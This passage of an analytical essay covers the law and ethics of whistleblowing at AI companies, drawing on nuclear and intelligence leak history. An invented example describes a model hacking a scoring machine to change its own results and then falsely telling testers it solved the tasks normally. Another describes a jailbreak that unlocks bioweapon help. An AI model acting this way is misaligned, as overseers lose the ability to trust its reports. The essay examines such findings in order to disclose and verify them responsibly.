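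The remaining channels would be roughly those that Snowden avoided, with the improvements made since. Staff and contractors could go to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees, and the law now forbids reprisals against both groups. It protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger involves no violation of law. In this one respect, people in intelligence agencies have a clearer right to speak than most engineers at AI companies in San Francisco.

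But the employee would have few people to tell, all of them inside the government, and would normally have no right to take a reprisal claim to a jury. Officials can also be slow to give the security instructions that a person needs before approaching the intelligence committees. A provision in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would require inspectors general to give those instructions within seven days.

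### One report, four recipients

Suppose a safety tester at a large AI developer in San Francisco writes a report showing that an unreleased model gives expert-level help in making a biological weapon once a simple trick gets around its safeguards. Managers intend to release the model anyway. The table sets out the tester's legal position as of December 2026.

| Recipient | The report shows a catastrophic danger but no broken law | It also shows a suspected violation | It quotes a classified government result |
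|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | SB 53 protects the tester | SB 53 or section 1102.5 protects the tester | Lawful only if the manager has a clearance and needs to know |
| California attorney general | SB 53 protects the tester, but trade secret immunity is doubtful | State law protects the tester, and the immunity covers a confidential report | Possible crime |
| Outside evaluator | No protection unless the company allows it | No clear protection | Possible crime, unless the government has authorised the evaluator to receive it |
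| Newspaper | No clear protection | No clear protection | Likely Espionage Act offence |

Telling the manager is the safest choice, and the law treats it as whistleblowing even though the report stays inside the company. SB 53 does not cover a product engineer as it covers the tester, so an engineer who sent the same report to the same manager would have narrower protection, which could depend on whether the release breaks the company's own published safety framework. That framework may therefore matter more to employees than the company intended.

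A report to the attorney general is nearly as safe if the tester suspects a violation and sends the report in confidence. If the tester doesn't suspect a violation, the company still isn't allowed to dismiss them for the report, but it could try a trade secret claim. A sensible company probably wouldn't, because the claim might itself count as retaliation and would look terrible.

Of the possible recipients, the evaluator is the one whose legal status people are most likely to misjudge. An organisation such as METR is legally a private party, even though it may know more about the subject than the attorney general's staff and may already be testing the same model under contract. Sending it the report is ordinary work if the company's agreement with the evaluator covers the report, and a leak otherwise. The tester might argue that the disclosure was made to an official indirectly, through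 the evaluator, which section 1833(b) seems to allow, but would have to show that the only purpose was to report a suspected violation.

A tester who gave the report to a newspaper would be relying on the company's reluctance to sue and on prosecutors' lack of interest. The newspaper would probably be free to publish the report if it had done nothing unlawful to get it, so the tester would again carry most of the risk.

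If a test result is classified, a tester who emails the report to a manager without clearance may have committed a crime, even though any careful employee would ordinarily send it.

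## Telling evidence of danger from dangerous knowledge

The harm a disclosure can do depends largely on what a stranger could do with it. Ellsberg and Snowden mainly exposed what a government was doing. The Pentagon Papers revealed a good deal about American dishonesty but did not explain how to build a weapon. Such material is *evidence of danger*, which shows that a hazard exists or that someone ignored it. *Dangerous knowledge* is information that itself gives the reader a harmful capability.

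Many documents contain both evidence of danger and dangerous knowledge, so it helps to check whether each page would let a reader do something harmful that they could not do before, and whether a sceptic would have less reason to believe the warning without it. A page that adds to the danger but not to the proof should almost always be removed, while a page that adds to both is harder to judge.

Most of the precedents are nuclear, partly because a bomb design is about as clear a case of dangerous knowledge as one could find.

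### Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who fled the Nazis and joined the British atomic project. From 1944 he worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the first atomic bombs. He passed information to Soviet intelligence between 1941 and 1949, including a description of the plutonium bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki. In his confession of January 1950, he said he had once had complete confidence in Soviet policy and had believed the Western Allies were deliberately letting Germany and the Soviet Union fight each other to the death. A British court sentenced him to fourteen years in prison, and he served nine.

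Theodore Hall, an American, was the youngest physicist at Los Alamos. In October 1944, the month he turned nineteen, he gave a Soviet agent a report on the laboratory's scientists and the basic science of the bomb while on leave in New York. He later supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Neither he nor Fuchs knew that the other was spying. American codebreakers identified Hall in 1950, but prosecutors never charged him, apparently because the main evidence was decrypted cables that the government wanted to keep secret.

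Hall explained in the 1990s that he had feared an American monopoly on the bomb would make the United States a menace, especially if it became fascist after the war. He also wrote that he had at first contemplated only "a brief encounter with a Soviet agent", to let Moscow know that the project existed. That would have been close to a warning. But a warning could not have broken the monopoly, so he handed over a design. An AI researcher who fears that one company will dominate the world could reason in the same way and give its model weights to a rival. The researcher might be as sincere as Ellsberg, but would be passing on dangerous knowledge rather than evidence of danger.

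The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a close copy of the American one, in August 1949. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet programme, estimates that espionage saved the programme one or two years. Soviet physicists would have built a bomb without help, and a shortage of uranium slowed them, but two independent descriptions of the American design let them check each against the other.

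The political effects are much harder to establish. Hall's admirers think that an earlier Soviet bomb may have deterred the United States from using nuclear weapons again, for example in Korea. Critics think it made Stalin more willing to approve the North Korean invasion in 1950. Both accounts are plausible, but neither is close to proven. Hall could not have taken the design back if he had guessed wrong. He later admitted that he had been wrong about the nature of the Soviet state.

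### The hydrogen bomb article

Howard Morland was a freelance writer and anti-nuclear campaigner, not a leaker, and had never held a clearance. He read encyclopedias, toured weapons factories with the Energy Department's permission and questioned scientists until he thought he knew how a hydrogen bomb worked. In February 1979 The Progressive, a left-wing monthly magazine, sent his article to the department and asked it to check the technical details.

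Judge Robert Warren (1979) recorded in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* that officials objected only to the technical parts of the magazine's H-bomb article and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused. Warren then proposed that a panel of five mediators, including weapons scientists and people from the media, decide what should be published. The editors turned that down too, according to a newspaper report of the time, *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*, and Warren barred them from publishing the disputed passages.

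Warren thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid failed approaches and build a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, since a bomb requires a large industry and many skilled people. He contrasted it with the Pentagon Papers, which covered events three to twenty years old and whose publication threatened little beyond embarrassment. He could find "no plausible reason why the public needs to know the technical details" to debate nuclear policy. He also relied on what he called the disparity of risk, because a later court could reverse a wrongful ban on a magazine but nobody could undo a nuclear war.

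The disparity of risk is a weaker argument than it looks, because it would justify suppressing almost anything if someone could describe a remote path from publication to catastrophe. Warren's point about the technical details is better, because the magazine could have left them out without weakening its argument much.

Morland (2005) later gave four reasons for publishing. He wanted to promote disarmament by showing that the bomb was an industrial product made of ordinary-looking components. He and his editors were confident that the article would do no harm and that the First Amendment would protect them from severe punishment. Once the government intervened, he also wanted a test case against the Atomic Energy Act.

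Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, wanted to show that the secrecy system was ineffective, and an amateur's successful reconstruction of the secret would be excellent evidence. On this view, the design was both the dangerous knowledge and the proof. But Morland could have shown it privately to a few weapons scientists or members of Congress, who could have told everyone else that he had succeeded. The same objection applies to a researcher who publishes a working method of defeating an AI model's safeguards to prove that they are weak.

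Experts disagreed about the harm the article could do. Warren relied heavily on Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had helped design the first atomic bombs and who thought the article contained concepts unknown outside the weapons programme. Morland, in *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence*, calls Ray Kidder, a weapon designer at the Livermore laboratory in California, the star witness for the other side. If two people who knew that much could disagree, a junior employee should probably hesitate before deciding alone that a technical passage is harmless.

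In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a report on hydrogen bomb tests on an open shelf at the Los Alamos library. The Progressive asked Warren to lift the ban, and he refused in a secret opinion that the defendants never got to read, according to EBSCO's summary of the case. In September a Wisconsin newspaper, the Madison Press Connection, printed a letter about bomb design by Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected such information as a hobby. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published its article in November.

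Morland had made mistakes, which is awkward for both sides. He says that the ideas the government tried to suppress, about exactly how one part of the bomb sets off the other, "were wrong anyway". He published corrections a month later, some of which he had learned from the court papers, so the government's lawsuit had helped him improve the design. A company that reacts to a leak by announcing which paragraphs are dangerous could make the same mistake as the government.

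Nobody has shown that the article helped any country build a hydrogen bomb. That is some evidence that it didn't, but a government that had used the article would probably have kept this secret.

### Information that is secret from birth

The Atomic Energy Act's "born secret" rule allowed the Energy Department to act against Morland. Under it, information about nuclear weapons is "classified from conception", in the words of MTSU's encyclopedia of the First Amendment. The information is secret without any official deciding so, and it stays secret until the government releases it.

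The Act calls this information Restricted Data, which covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. A person breaks the law by disclosing Restricted Data with reason to believe that the disclosure will injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage. No higher court has decided whether the government can apply this law to a private citizen's own deductions, because the Progressive case ended before the appeals court could rule.

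Nobody seems to have put a full equivalent for AI before Congress. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, said in late 2024 that Biden administration officials had told him the government could classify the mathematics behind AI, as it had once classified areas of physics. He opposed the administration and was describing a private meeting, so his account is weak evidence of any plan. The classified testing that President Trump ordered in 2026 makes only the government's own results secret.

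Some AI policy researchers proposed a milder arrangement in 2024. Developers and outside researchers would report dangerous capabilities to a federal coordinator, who would alert the agencies able to prepare for them before the public learned of them. This would give defenders time without making anyone's ideas illegal.

A born-secret rule would work poorly for AI. A bomb design has few peaceful uses, but the methods that make a model dangerous are mostly the same ones that make it useful, and thousands of people already work with them. A more serious problem for whistleblowers is that "all data concerning" a weapon includes evidence that someone is handling it recklessly, so an AI law with the same wording would cover incident logs as well as exploits. A narrow rule for model weights and working attacks would be easier to defend.

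In a 1979 brief that impressed Warren, the Federation of American Scientists suggested that recombinant DNA might one day produce means of destruction that nobody should publish, while also raising policy questions that the public badly needed to discuss. It urged the parties to settle such conflicts outside court.

### Mordechai Vanunu

Mordechai Vanunu worked as a technician at Israel's nuclear research centre near Dimona from the mid-1970s until 1985. Israel had never admitted to having nuclear weapons. He secretly took several dozen photographs inside the plant and in 1986 brought them to the Sunday Times in London. He had come to oppose nuclear weapons, and he believed that Israelis and the rest of the world were entitled to know that his country was making them.

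The Sunday Times had experts check Vanunu's account before publishing it. Frank Barnaby, a physicist who had worked on British nuclear weapons, questioned him at length, and Theodore Taylor, a former American bomb designer, examined the photographs. Both found the material convincing. The paper reported in October that Israel might have as many as 200 warheads. By then Israeli agents had lured Vanunu to Rome and abducted him. A court convicted him of treason and espionage, and he served eighteen years, eleven of them in solitary confinement, as Morland notes.

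The disclosure changed what outsiders believed about the size and sophistication of the arsenal. It changed little in Israel, which still neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons. Avner Cohen, a historian of the programme, has described how this policy survived. Many later estimates put the arsenal nearer to ninety warheads, so the headline number may have been too high even though the central claim was right.

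Vanunu's material was harder to classify than Ellsberg's or Hall's. It was evidence of an arsenal, which citizens could use in a debate, but its photographs of production equipment and weapon components could in principle help another country's engineers. Barnaby and Taylor needed that detail to judge his account, because only somebody with real access could have got it right. The newspaper's readers mostly just needed to know that two qualified people had seen it and believed it. The Sunday Times still printed a good deal about the plant's layout and processes, and could probably have made its case with less.

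### Ellsberg's nuclear papers

Ellsberg thought his most important secrets were about nuclear war. *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts* (Ellsberg 2009) describes his six years of research and consulting on the command of nuclear forces, war planning and nuclear crises. In 1961 he saw the military's own estimate of how many people its planned strikes would kill. According to a profile on the history site Bunk, it was about 600 million, not counting any Americans who died in a counterattack. He had assumed the planners did not know how destructive their plans were, and he was appalled to find that they did.

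Daniel Ellsberg copied thousands of pages of nuclear documents along with the Pentagon Papers. According to a review in Undark, he made what he called a "tactical judgment" to release the Vietnam papers first, while the war was going on, and to hold the nuclear papers back until the reaction had settled. When the FBI began looking for him, he gave the nuclear papers to his brother Harry, who put them in a cardboard box inside a rubbish bag and buried them in his compost heap. Harry later moved them to the town dump at Hastings-on-Hudson, New York. That summer, Tropical Storm Doria collapsed the slope where they lay, the Concord Monitor reports, and nobody ever found them.

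Because the nuclear papers were lost, Ellsberg never had to decide which of them to publish, a harder decision than the one he is remembered for. The death estimate was evidence of danger, and publishing it would not have taught anyone how to kill. But the papers also included operational plans for general nuclear war that he had drafted, and such plans can expose targets, procedures and weaknesses in the chain of command. He withheld four volumes on diplomacy from the newspapers in 1971, and the nuclear papers would have needed much more careful filtering. He does not seem to have thought that a good cause justified revealing every secret. In 1979 he told Morland that nuclear weapon designs should stay secret.

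One nuclear document survived, a study that Morton Halperin wrote for RAND in 1966 about the 1958 crisis, when Chinese forces shelled islands held by Taiwan. The government had released a version in 1975 with passages missing. Ellsberg put the complete text on his website in 2017, but few people noticed. He drew attention to it through the New York Times in May 2021, during renewed tension over Taiwan. The restored passages showed that American commanders had pressed for plans to use nuclear weapons against mainland China and had accepted that the Soviet Union might retaliate with nuclear weapons.

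Ellsberg said he hoped prosecutors would charge him so that he could challenge the Espionage Act in court, but they never did, and he died in 2023. The study was still formally secret, but it is hard to see what anyone could have done with it except argue about policy. It is the easiest disclosure in this section to defend, in large part because of its age. Arguments among generals are still evidence after sixty years, but an enemy can do little with military dispositions that old.

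### Sorting what an AI company holds

The table shows how seven kinds of material rate on the two questions. The ratings are rough, because a single document can be much better or worse than is typical of its kind.

| Material | Does it prove danger? | Does it give a stranger a capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Overruled warnings | Yes, that managers knew; less so that the warning was correct | Hardly ever, apart from technical attachments |
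| Incident logs | Yes, often strongly | Some, if they contain passwords, addresses or attack commands |
| Evaluation scores | Partly; a score means little without the test conditions | Very little, though they may show a thief which model to steal |
| Evaluation transcripts | Yes, often better than anything else | From none to a great deal, depending on the subject |
| Security weaknesses | Yes | Yes, until someone fixes them |
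| Training methods | Occasionally | Yes, for anyone with enough computing power |
| Model weights | Yes in principle, since outsiders could test the model | Yes, completely and permanently |

Overruled warnings most closely resemble the Pentagon Papers, because both show a gap between what an organisation knew and what it told people. But an official who predicted disaster in Vietnam may have been wrong, and so may a researcher who warns about a model. A leaked memo in which a researcher calls a model unsafe proves only that the researcher said so. It is much stronger evidence when it comes with the test results that prompted it.

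Transcripts vary the most in how dangerous they are to publish. When a model falsely denies to a tester that it altered a file, readers of the transcript learn something important about the model and gain no power to hurt anyone. But a transcript in which a model correctly explains how to make a pathogen more contagious is proof of danger because readers could use the explanation to cause harm, so the stronger the evidence is, the more dangerous it is to publish. In that case, a whistleblower can replace the answers with a score, an expert's signed assessment and a description of the questions, although each is less convincing than the answers themselves.

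People in computer security have a reasonable custom of reporting a flaw to whoever can fix it, waiting a fixed period, often ninety days, and then publishing. An employee of an AI company who finds that an outsider could steal its model weights could say publicly that the company has ignored a serious weakness for six months, without saying where the weakness is. This does draw thieves' attention to the company, though they would probably have been interested anyway.

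The danger of disclosing a training method is easy to underestimate, because a description of an algorithm looks harmless next to a bomb. An insider would usually disclose one because it makes a model harder to understand or control. The insider can report that a company plans to train a model whose reasoning people cannot read, and leave out how. Even that can help a rival. One of the most valuable facts about the atomic bomb was that it worked, and everyone learned that in August 1945. Similarly, a rival that hears a particular approach has succeeded can stop spending money on the alternatives. Warren worried about this kind of help in avoiding blind alleys.

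Model weights are the simplest case. Publishing them would let independent researchers check claims about the model, but it would also give the model to everyone else, including people who would remove its safeguards. An evaluator who can query the model on the company's own computers can check nearly as much, so a whistleblower would probably never need to release a dangerous model's weights to warn people about it.

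### An invented report and its appendix

In an invented example, a company gives an unreleased model forty security tasks in a sealed test system. In eleven of them, the model breaks into the machine that records the scores and changes its own result. When testers ask how it passed, it says in nine of the eleven cases that it solved the task normally. A tester writes a report concluding that the model deceived them. An appendix contains the working exploit code, which attacks an unpatched flaw in server software that thousands of organisations use. Managers decide to release the model anyway, and the tester considers giving the report to someone outside the company.

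Supporting the claim of deception takes a lot of detail. The disclosure has to keep the model's instructions, because the model may have had permission to attack anything in the system. It also has to keep the exact wording of the testers' questions and the model's answers, and the log entries showing that the model changed each score before it answered. Readers need all the counts, including the twenty-nine tasks in which nothing went wrong, and any evidence that rules out an honest mistake, such as a line in the model's working notes about hiding the change. If the complaint is that managers ignored the result, the disclosure should also include their decision.

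The whistleblower can remove the exploit code, the name and version of the software, the commands in the logs and any part of the model's notes that explains the flaw. One sentence can replace all of this by saying that the model used a previously unknown flaw to take control of the scoring machine. The whistleblower has to make these cuts throughout the report, because a single error message left in a log might identify the software. Even the replacement sentence is not perfectly safe, because attackers who read it learn that there is a flaw to find.

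Readers then cannot check that the break-in happened, and the accusation depends on it. If a bug in the test system had changed the scores, the model's answers would have been true. The company could claim this, and an outsider with only the edited report could not tell who was right.

Publishing the exploit in the appendix would add a great deal of danger but little public proof. Anyone could run the code and confirm that the flaw is real, but only someone with access to the model and the original logs could confirm that the model wrote the code and lied afterwards.

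A better course is to have somebody qualified examine the full report in private, as Barnaby and Taylor did for the Sunday Times. The software's maker needs the code anyway to fix the flaw, and can confirm that the code works. A third-party evaluator with access to the model could repeat the test. The tester could also publish a cryptographic hash of the appendix, a short string of characters computed from the file. When the flaw is fixed and the appendix comes out, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the file has not been altered, though this does not show that its contents are accurate.

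The public must still trust a few experts, some of whom may depend on the company for access to its models. It must also trust the tester, who might remove an inconvenient instruction along with the exploit, such as one telling the model to get a passing score by any means. Readers of the edited version would never notice, so whoever verifies the report should see all of it, including the pages that weaken the tester's case.

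## What the leaks changed and what they cost

Some of what followed the Pentagon Papers and the Snowden stories would have happened anyway, though people tend to credit or blame the leaker for all of it. Showing that a leak caused something requires tracing each step from the documents to the result and asking what would probably have happened if nobody had published them.

### Did the Pentagon Papers shorten the war?

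Most Americans had turned against the war before the first story appeared in June 1971. In August 1968 Gallup first found that a majority thought sending troops had been a mistake, and by May 1971 the figure was 61 per cent. The troops were already leaving too. Their number in Vietnam fell from about 543,000 in the spring of 1969 to about 240,000 at the end of June 1971, and Nixon had announced in April that another 100,000 would go by December. The National Security Archive's *Brief for the United States (Secret Portion)*, a commentary on the government's secret arguments in the newspapers' case, says withdrawal was by then "accepted and publicly known policy".

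It is hard to find any sign that the Pentagon Papers leak sped up the US withdrawal from Vietnam. Nixon mined Haiphong harbour in May 1972 and bombed Hanoi that December. In November, between the two, he won 49 states against George McGovern, who had promised to end the war. On 22 June 1971, nine days after the first story, the Senate voted for a withdrawal within nine months. The leak may have won a few votes for this nonbinding proposal, but support for such measures had been growing since 1970, and Congress removed the deadline before passing the bill.

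Ellsberg accepted that the papers had not changed Nixon's policy, but argued that the White House's reaction to them helped to end the war. According to CJR's *Did the Pentagon Papers matter?* (2016), Nixon was slow to object to a study of his predecessors' mistakes and became furious only after talking to Kissinger. His aides also feared that Ellsberg held documents about their own plans. In July 1971 they set up a unit to stop leaks, known as the Plumbers. Two of its members, Howard Hunt and Gordon Liddy, organised the burglary of Ellsberg's psychiatrist's office. In June 1972 they organised the break-in at the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building, where police caught the burglars. Nixon resigned in August 1974.

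The leak clearly led to the Plumbers, which the White House created in response, but it is less clear that the Plumbers led to Watergate. By the time of the Watergate break-in, Hunt and Liddy were collecting political intelligence for Nixon's re-election campaign, which might have found other burglars without them. Even before the leak, the White House had wiretapped officials and reporters in 1969, and Nixon had briefly approved a plan for illegal break-ins in 1970. But the leak probably made the cover-up worse, because Hunt knew about the Plumbers' earlier burglary, which gave Nixon's aides an extra reason to buy his silence.

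Watergate may in turn have affected the war. In the summer of 1973 Congress banned American military action in Indochina, starting on 15 August. Nixon had privately promised South Vietnam's president that he would respond with force if the North broke the peace agreement, and without the scandal he might have defeated the ban. When the North attacked in 1975, the United States did not send bombers, and Saigon fell in April.

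The leak almost certainly did not shorten the American ground war, which was over by the end of 1972. It may have shortened the war between the two Vietnamese armies, if Nixon would otherwise have bombed again and if the bombing would have kept South Vietnam fighting. Both conditions are guesses, and the link they rest on is itself doubtful. Ellsberg could not have planned for any of this, because it depended on people working for Nixon committing a burglary.

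The effect on newspapers is much clearer. When the New York Times received some of Snowden's files in 2013, its editor, Jill Abramson, asked whether the 1971 ruling still protected the paper. According to CJR, lawyers answered in a thirty-page memo that the presumption against censorship was very heavy, and the Times published. In London that July, Guardian journalists destroyed their own hard drives with grinders and drills while government agents watched.

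### How Congress came to end bulk collection of phone records

The effects of leaking the Verizon order are easier to trace, because the institutions that responded explained why they acted. A week after the first story, thirteen senators asked the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency within the executive branch, to investigate. In *Statement of David Medine* (2014), the board's chairman told Congress how the phone records programme worked.

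The NSA collected records of nearly all calls that certain companies handled, and kept them for five years. An analyst could start a search from one number, the "seed", only if a designated official had reasonable grounds to connect it with terrorism. The analyst could then retrieve the records of every number in contact with the seed, and repeat this step twice, each time starting from the numbers just found. If each phone had contact with a hundred others, the three steps would reach a million phones.

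The Board, which had access to classified briefings, could not identify "a single instance" in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation of a threat to the United States. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped identify one unknown terrorism suspect. He was not planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him without it. The Board also concluded that the programme was unlawful. Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation, but the NSA was collecting records that had no connection to any investigation when it acquired them. The Board found no evidence that anyone had deliberately misused the records. Two of its five members dissented from the recommendation to end the programme.

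Medine noted that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had approved the programme since May 2006, but that no judge wrote an opinion explaining why it was lawful until August 2013. The court heard only from the government. It seems unlikely that the court would have written that opinion, or the Board examined the programme, if the Guardian had not published the order.

The order also let people sue. In February 2013 the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was intercepting their communications. After June, the American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, could use the order to show that the NSA had its records. In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015) a federal appeals court in New York held that Section 215 did not authorise bulk collection. The court did not order the NSA to stop, because Congress was about to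 decide the matter.

A reform bill failed in the Senate in November 2014. In February 2015, a year after the Board's report, the government had still not followed the Board's main recommendation (Common Dreams, 2015). But Section 215 was due to expire on 1 June 2015, so supporters of the programme could no longer preserve it just by blocking reform bills and had to pass a bill of their own. They failed, the section lapsed, and on 2 June Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act. The Act ended bulk collection, required the government to ask phone companies for records connected to a specific number or similar term, and allowed outside lawyers to argue before the surveillance court in important cases.

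Later evidence supports the Board's view that the country lost little. The NSA abandoned the replacement programme in 2019 after technical errors. It had cost about $100 million and had twice produced information that the FBI did not already have.

Bulk collection had arguably helped to identify only one suspect, Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver convicted of sending money to a Somali terrorist group. Officials had cited his case as proof of the programme's value. In *United States v. Moalin* (2020), a federal appeals court held that the collection had been illegal and might have been unconstitutional. After reading the secret record, the judges wrote that it did not support the impression officials had given of the programme's importance to the case. They still upheld the conviction, because the illegal collection had not tainted the evidence at trial.

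Section 215 would have come up for renewal in 2015 even without Snowden's leaks. But Congress had already extended it twice while the programme was running in secret, and would probably have done so again.

### Encryption and European courts

Technology companies had started to encrypt more of their traffic before 2013, and the leaks sped this up. Google was already encrypting the links between its data centres when the Washington Post reported that the NSA was tapping them, and it finished soon afterwards. WhatsApp completed end-to-end encryption for about a billion users in 2016. That year Clapper said that Snowden had brought forward the spread of commercial encryption by seven years, a figure he attributed to the NSA. He meant this as a complaint, and Snowden said he was prouder of it than of any other accusation against him. The estimate is rough, but both men thought the effect was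 large. They disagreed about whether it was good or bad, and it was surely both, since the same encryption that protects bank customers also hides terrorists' messages.

In June 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, used the leaked documents to complain to the Irish data regulator that Facebook was sending his data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could collect it through PRISM. His case reached the EU's highest court, which in 2015 struck down Safe Harbour, the arrangement under which thousands of companies moved personal data to the United States. In 2020 the court struck down the replacement, partly because Europeans had no adequate way to challenge surveillance under Section 702. President Biden responded in 2022 with new limits on surveillance and a special review body for foreigners' complaints, and an EU court upheld a third arrangement in 2025. Without the PRISM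 slides, Schrems would have found it much harder to show that American agencies were obtaining data from the companies.

### What survived, and where Section 702 stands

The NSA lost its bulk phone records program but kept nearly all its other programs. In July 2014, the Oversight Board found that Section 702 was valuable and that its core was lawful, and Congress renewed it in 2018 and 2024. Agencies use Section 702 to collect the communications of nearly 350,000 foreign targets a year, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). The FBI can search this material for Americans' messages without a warrant.

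Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection has continued because a court approves it a year at a time and the law lets each approval remain in force until it expires. The current approval runs until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). In the meantime, companies that refuse to hand over data risk fines of $250,000 a day (KIOS, *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed*, 2026). In November, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified that the lapse had caused no substantial fall in collection (reported in Banner and Backbone, *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*).

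Snowden deserves little credit for the surveillance program's lapse. Congress had passed two short extensions in April. Democrats refused to support another after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official with no known national security experience, as acting intelligence director. The House then voted 218 to 198 against a temporary extension, according to WSOC-TV's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*.

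His influence shows more in what the two sides are arguing about. Privacy advocates want to require warrants for searches of Americans' messages, and they cite improper FBI searches for information about the rioters of 6 January 2021 and the racial justice protesters of 2020. The public learned of these searches from surveillance court opinions, which the USA FREEDOM Act required the government to review for release.

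Supporters of Section 702 hoped to renew it before the new Congress met. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported that some wanted to put the renewal in the annual defence bill. Ron Wyden, who has opposed the law for years, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform. As of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to use the defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

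### The harm officials predicted

The Supreme Court agreed to hear the Pentagon Papers case on 25 June 1971 and heard it the next day. In that time Erwin Griswold, who argued the government's case as Solicitor General, prepared a secret brief listing eleven items whose release he said would do grave damage. The National Security Archive later checked all eleven against the documents.

Several of Griswold's claims did not fit the facts. He warned about the volumes on peace negotiations, but Ellsberg had withheld those from the newspapers. He warned that the study named CIA agents still active in Southeast Asia, but the only clandestine officer it identified had left the agency. He objected to a footnote about the kinds of weapons the Soviet Union could send to North Vietnam. Pentagon censors deleted that footnote from one volume of the government's edition but left an identical one in another.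 He feared the effect of revealing that American commanders had considered using nuclear weapons if China attacked Thailand, although the United States had openly made nuclear threats against China in the 1950s. The Archive campaigns for openness and is not a neutral judge, but it published the passages with its comments, so readers can check them.

In 1989 Griswold wrote in the Washington Post that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from the publication of the Pentagon Papers. He added that officials classify far too much and mainly worry about embarrassment. Ben Bradlee, who had edited the Post, gave a stronger version in PBS's *The Pentagon Papers*, claiming Griswold had admitted that there was "not a single matter involving national security" in the study. As a lawyer, Griswold would not necessarily have heard about every source who stopped talking. His statement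 is still good evidence, because it meant admitting that he had argued for censorship on weak grounds.

In the Manning case, too, officials predicted more harm than they later proved, though the gap was smaller. In July 2010 Admiral Mike Mullen, the country's most senior military officer, said that WikiLeaks might already have blood on its hands. At Manning's sentencing three years later, Brigadier General Robert Carr, who had led the Pentagon's damage review, testified that the Taliban had killed an Afghan man in connection with the leak, the only such death he knew of. Under questioning he conceded that the man's name was not in the leaked files, and the judge disregarded his testimony about the killing.

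That does not make the Manning disclosures harmless. In its final review, released with heavy redactions in 2017, the Pentagon expected no significant strategic effect from the Afghan reports but warned of serious danger to informants and other Afghans identified in them. American officials said they had moved some people to safety, which, if true, partly explains why there are no known deaths. Mexico and Ecuador also forced out American ambassadors over the ambassadors' leaked cables.

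The House Intelligence Committee's claims about Snowden are the hardest to assess. It wrote in 2016 that he had done tremendous damage, which would eventually cost billions of dollars to repair. One of its more specific claims concerns thirteen high-risk issues that the Defense Department had identified. Eight of them involved military capabilities, and the committee said that American troops would be at greater risk if Russia or China had obtained the information. This claim does not show that either country had obtained it.

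### Why secret harms are hard to prove or disprove

Suppose a terrorism suspect stops using email in July 2013. He may have read about PRISM, been frightened by a friend's arrest, or bought a new phone. The NSA sees only that it has lost him. If it has good evidence that a leak was the cause, that evidence probably comes from another source, and publishing it would put that source at risk too. Outsiders therefore often can't tell an agency that has suffered a real loss from one that is exaggerating.

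Damage assessors count what the leaked files exposed because they can seldom measure the harm that followed. They cannot know which files a foreign service has read, so they tend to assume the worst. That is sensible for an agency deciding which codes to change, but a prosecutor or politician who repeats the count as an estimate of what happened overstates the harm.

Officials often give the press no specifics about the harm they predict. In 2005 the White House urged the Washington Post not to report that the CIA was running secret prisons abroad, warning that allies would stop cooperating and that terrorists might retaliate. The Post withheld the countries' names but printed "Eastern Europe", which led European investigators to Poland, Lithuania and Romania. CJR reports that terrorists attacked none of the three and that all remained on good terms with Washington. A reasonable forecast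 may not come true, but officials have made enough vague warnings that another should now carry little weight.

The best way to check claims that rest on secret evidence is probably to let someone independent see it. In June 2013 Keith Alexander, the NSA director, said surveillance had helped to disrupt more than fifty terrorist plots. Senators with clearances pressed him, and by October he had conceded that only one or two of the cases depended on the phone records. The Oversight Board and the judges in Moalin's appeal then checked the record themselves. They all tested claims about the programme's benefits, but no comparable reviewer has tested the claims about the harm Snowden did.

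### What organisations do after a leak

Governments respond to leaks by restricting access. The State Department disconnected its database of diplomatic cables from the military network Manning had used. In 2011 President Obama ordered every agency that handles classified information to set up an insider-threat programme to monitor staff computer use and look for signs of disloyalty or distress. After Snowden, the NSA required two people to be present for some sensitive work and said it would replace about 90 per cent of its system administrators with automated systems.

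Some of these restrictions were overdue, since a private in Iraq did not need access to a quarter of a million diplomatic cables. But agencies had widened access after September 2001 with good reason, having failed to share what they knew about the hijackers. Each new restriction brings back some of that danger. Monitoring also gives staff another reason to keep their doubts to themselves. The restrictions apply to everyone, including staff who would never have leaked anything.

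AI companies could react in the same way, and safety staff and outside evaluators would be the most exposed. Safety staff need to see other teams' work, so they look like an obvious risk to anyone trying to limit how many people could leak. Evaluators depend mostly on contracts that the company can decline to renew. The law still required the NSA to answer to inspectors general and congressional committees after a leak, but an AI company that shut out its evaluators might have to answer to hardly anyone who could examine its models in detail. A leak that exposed one bad test result could then prevent outsiders from learning about later ones.

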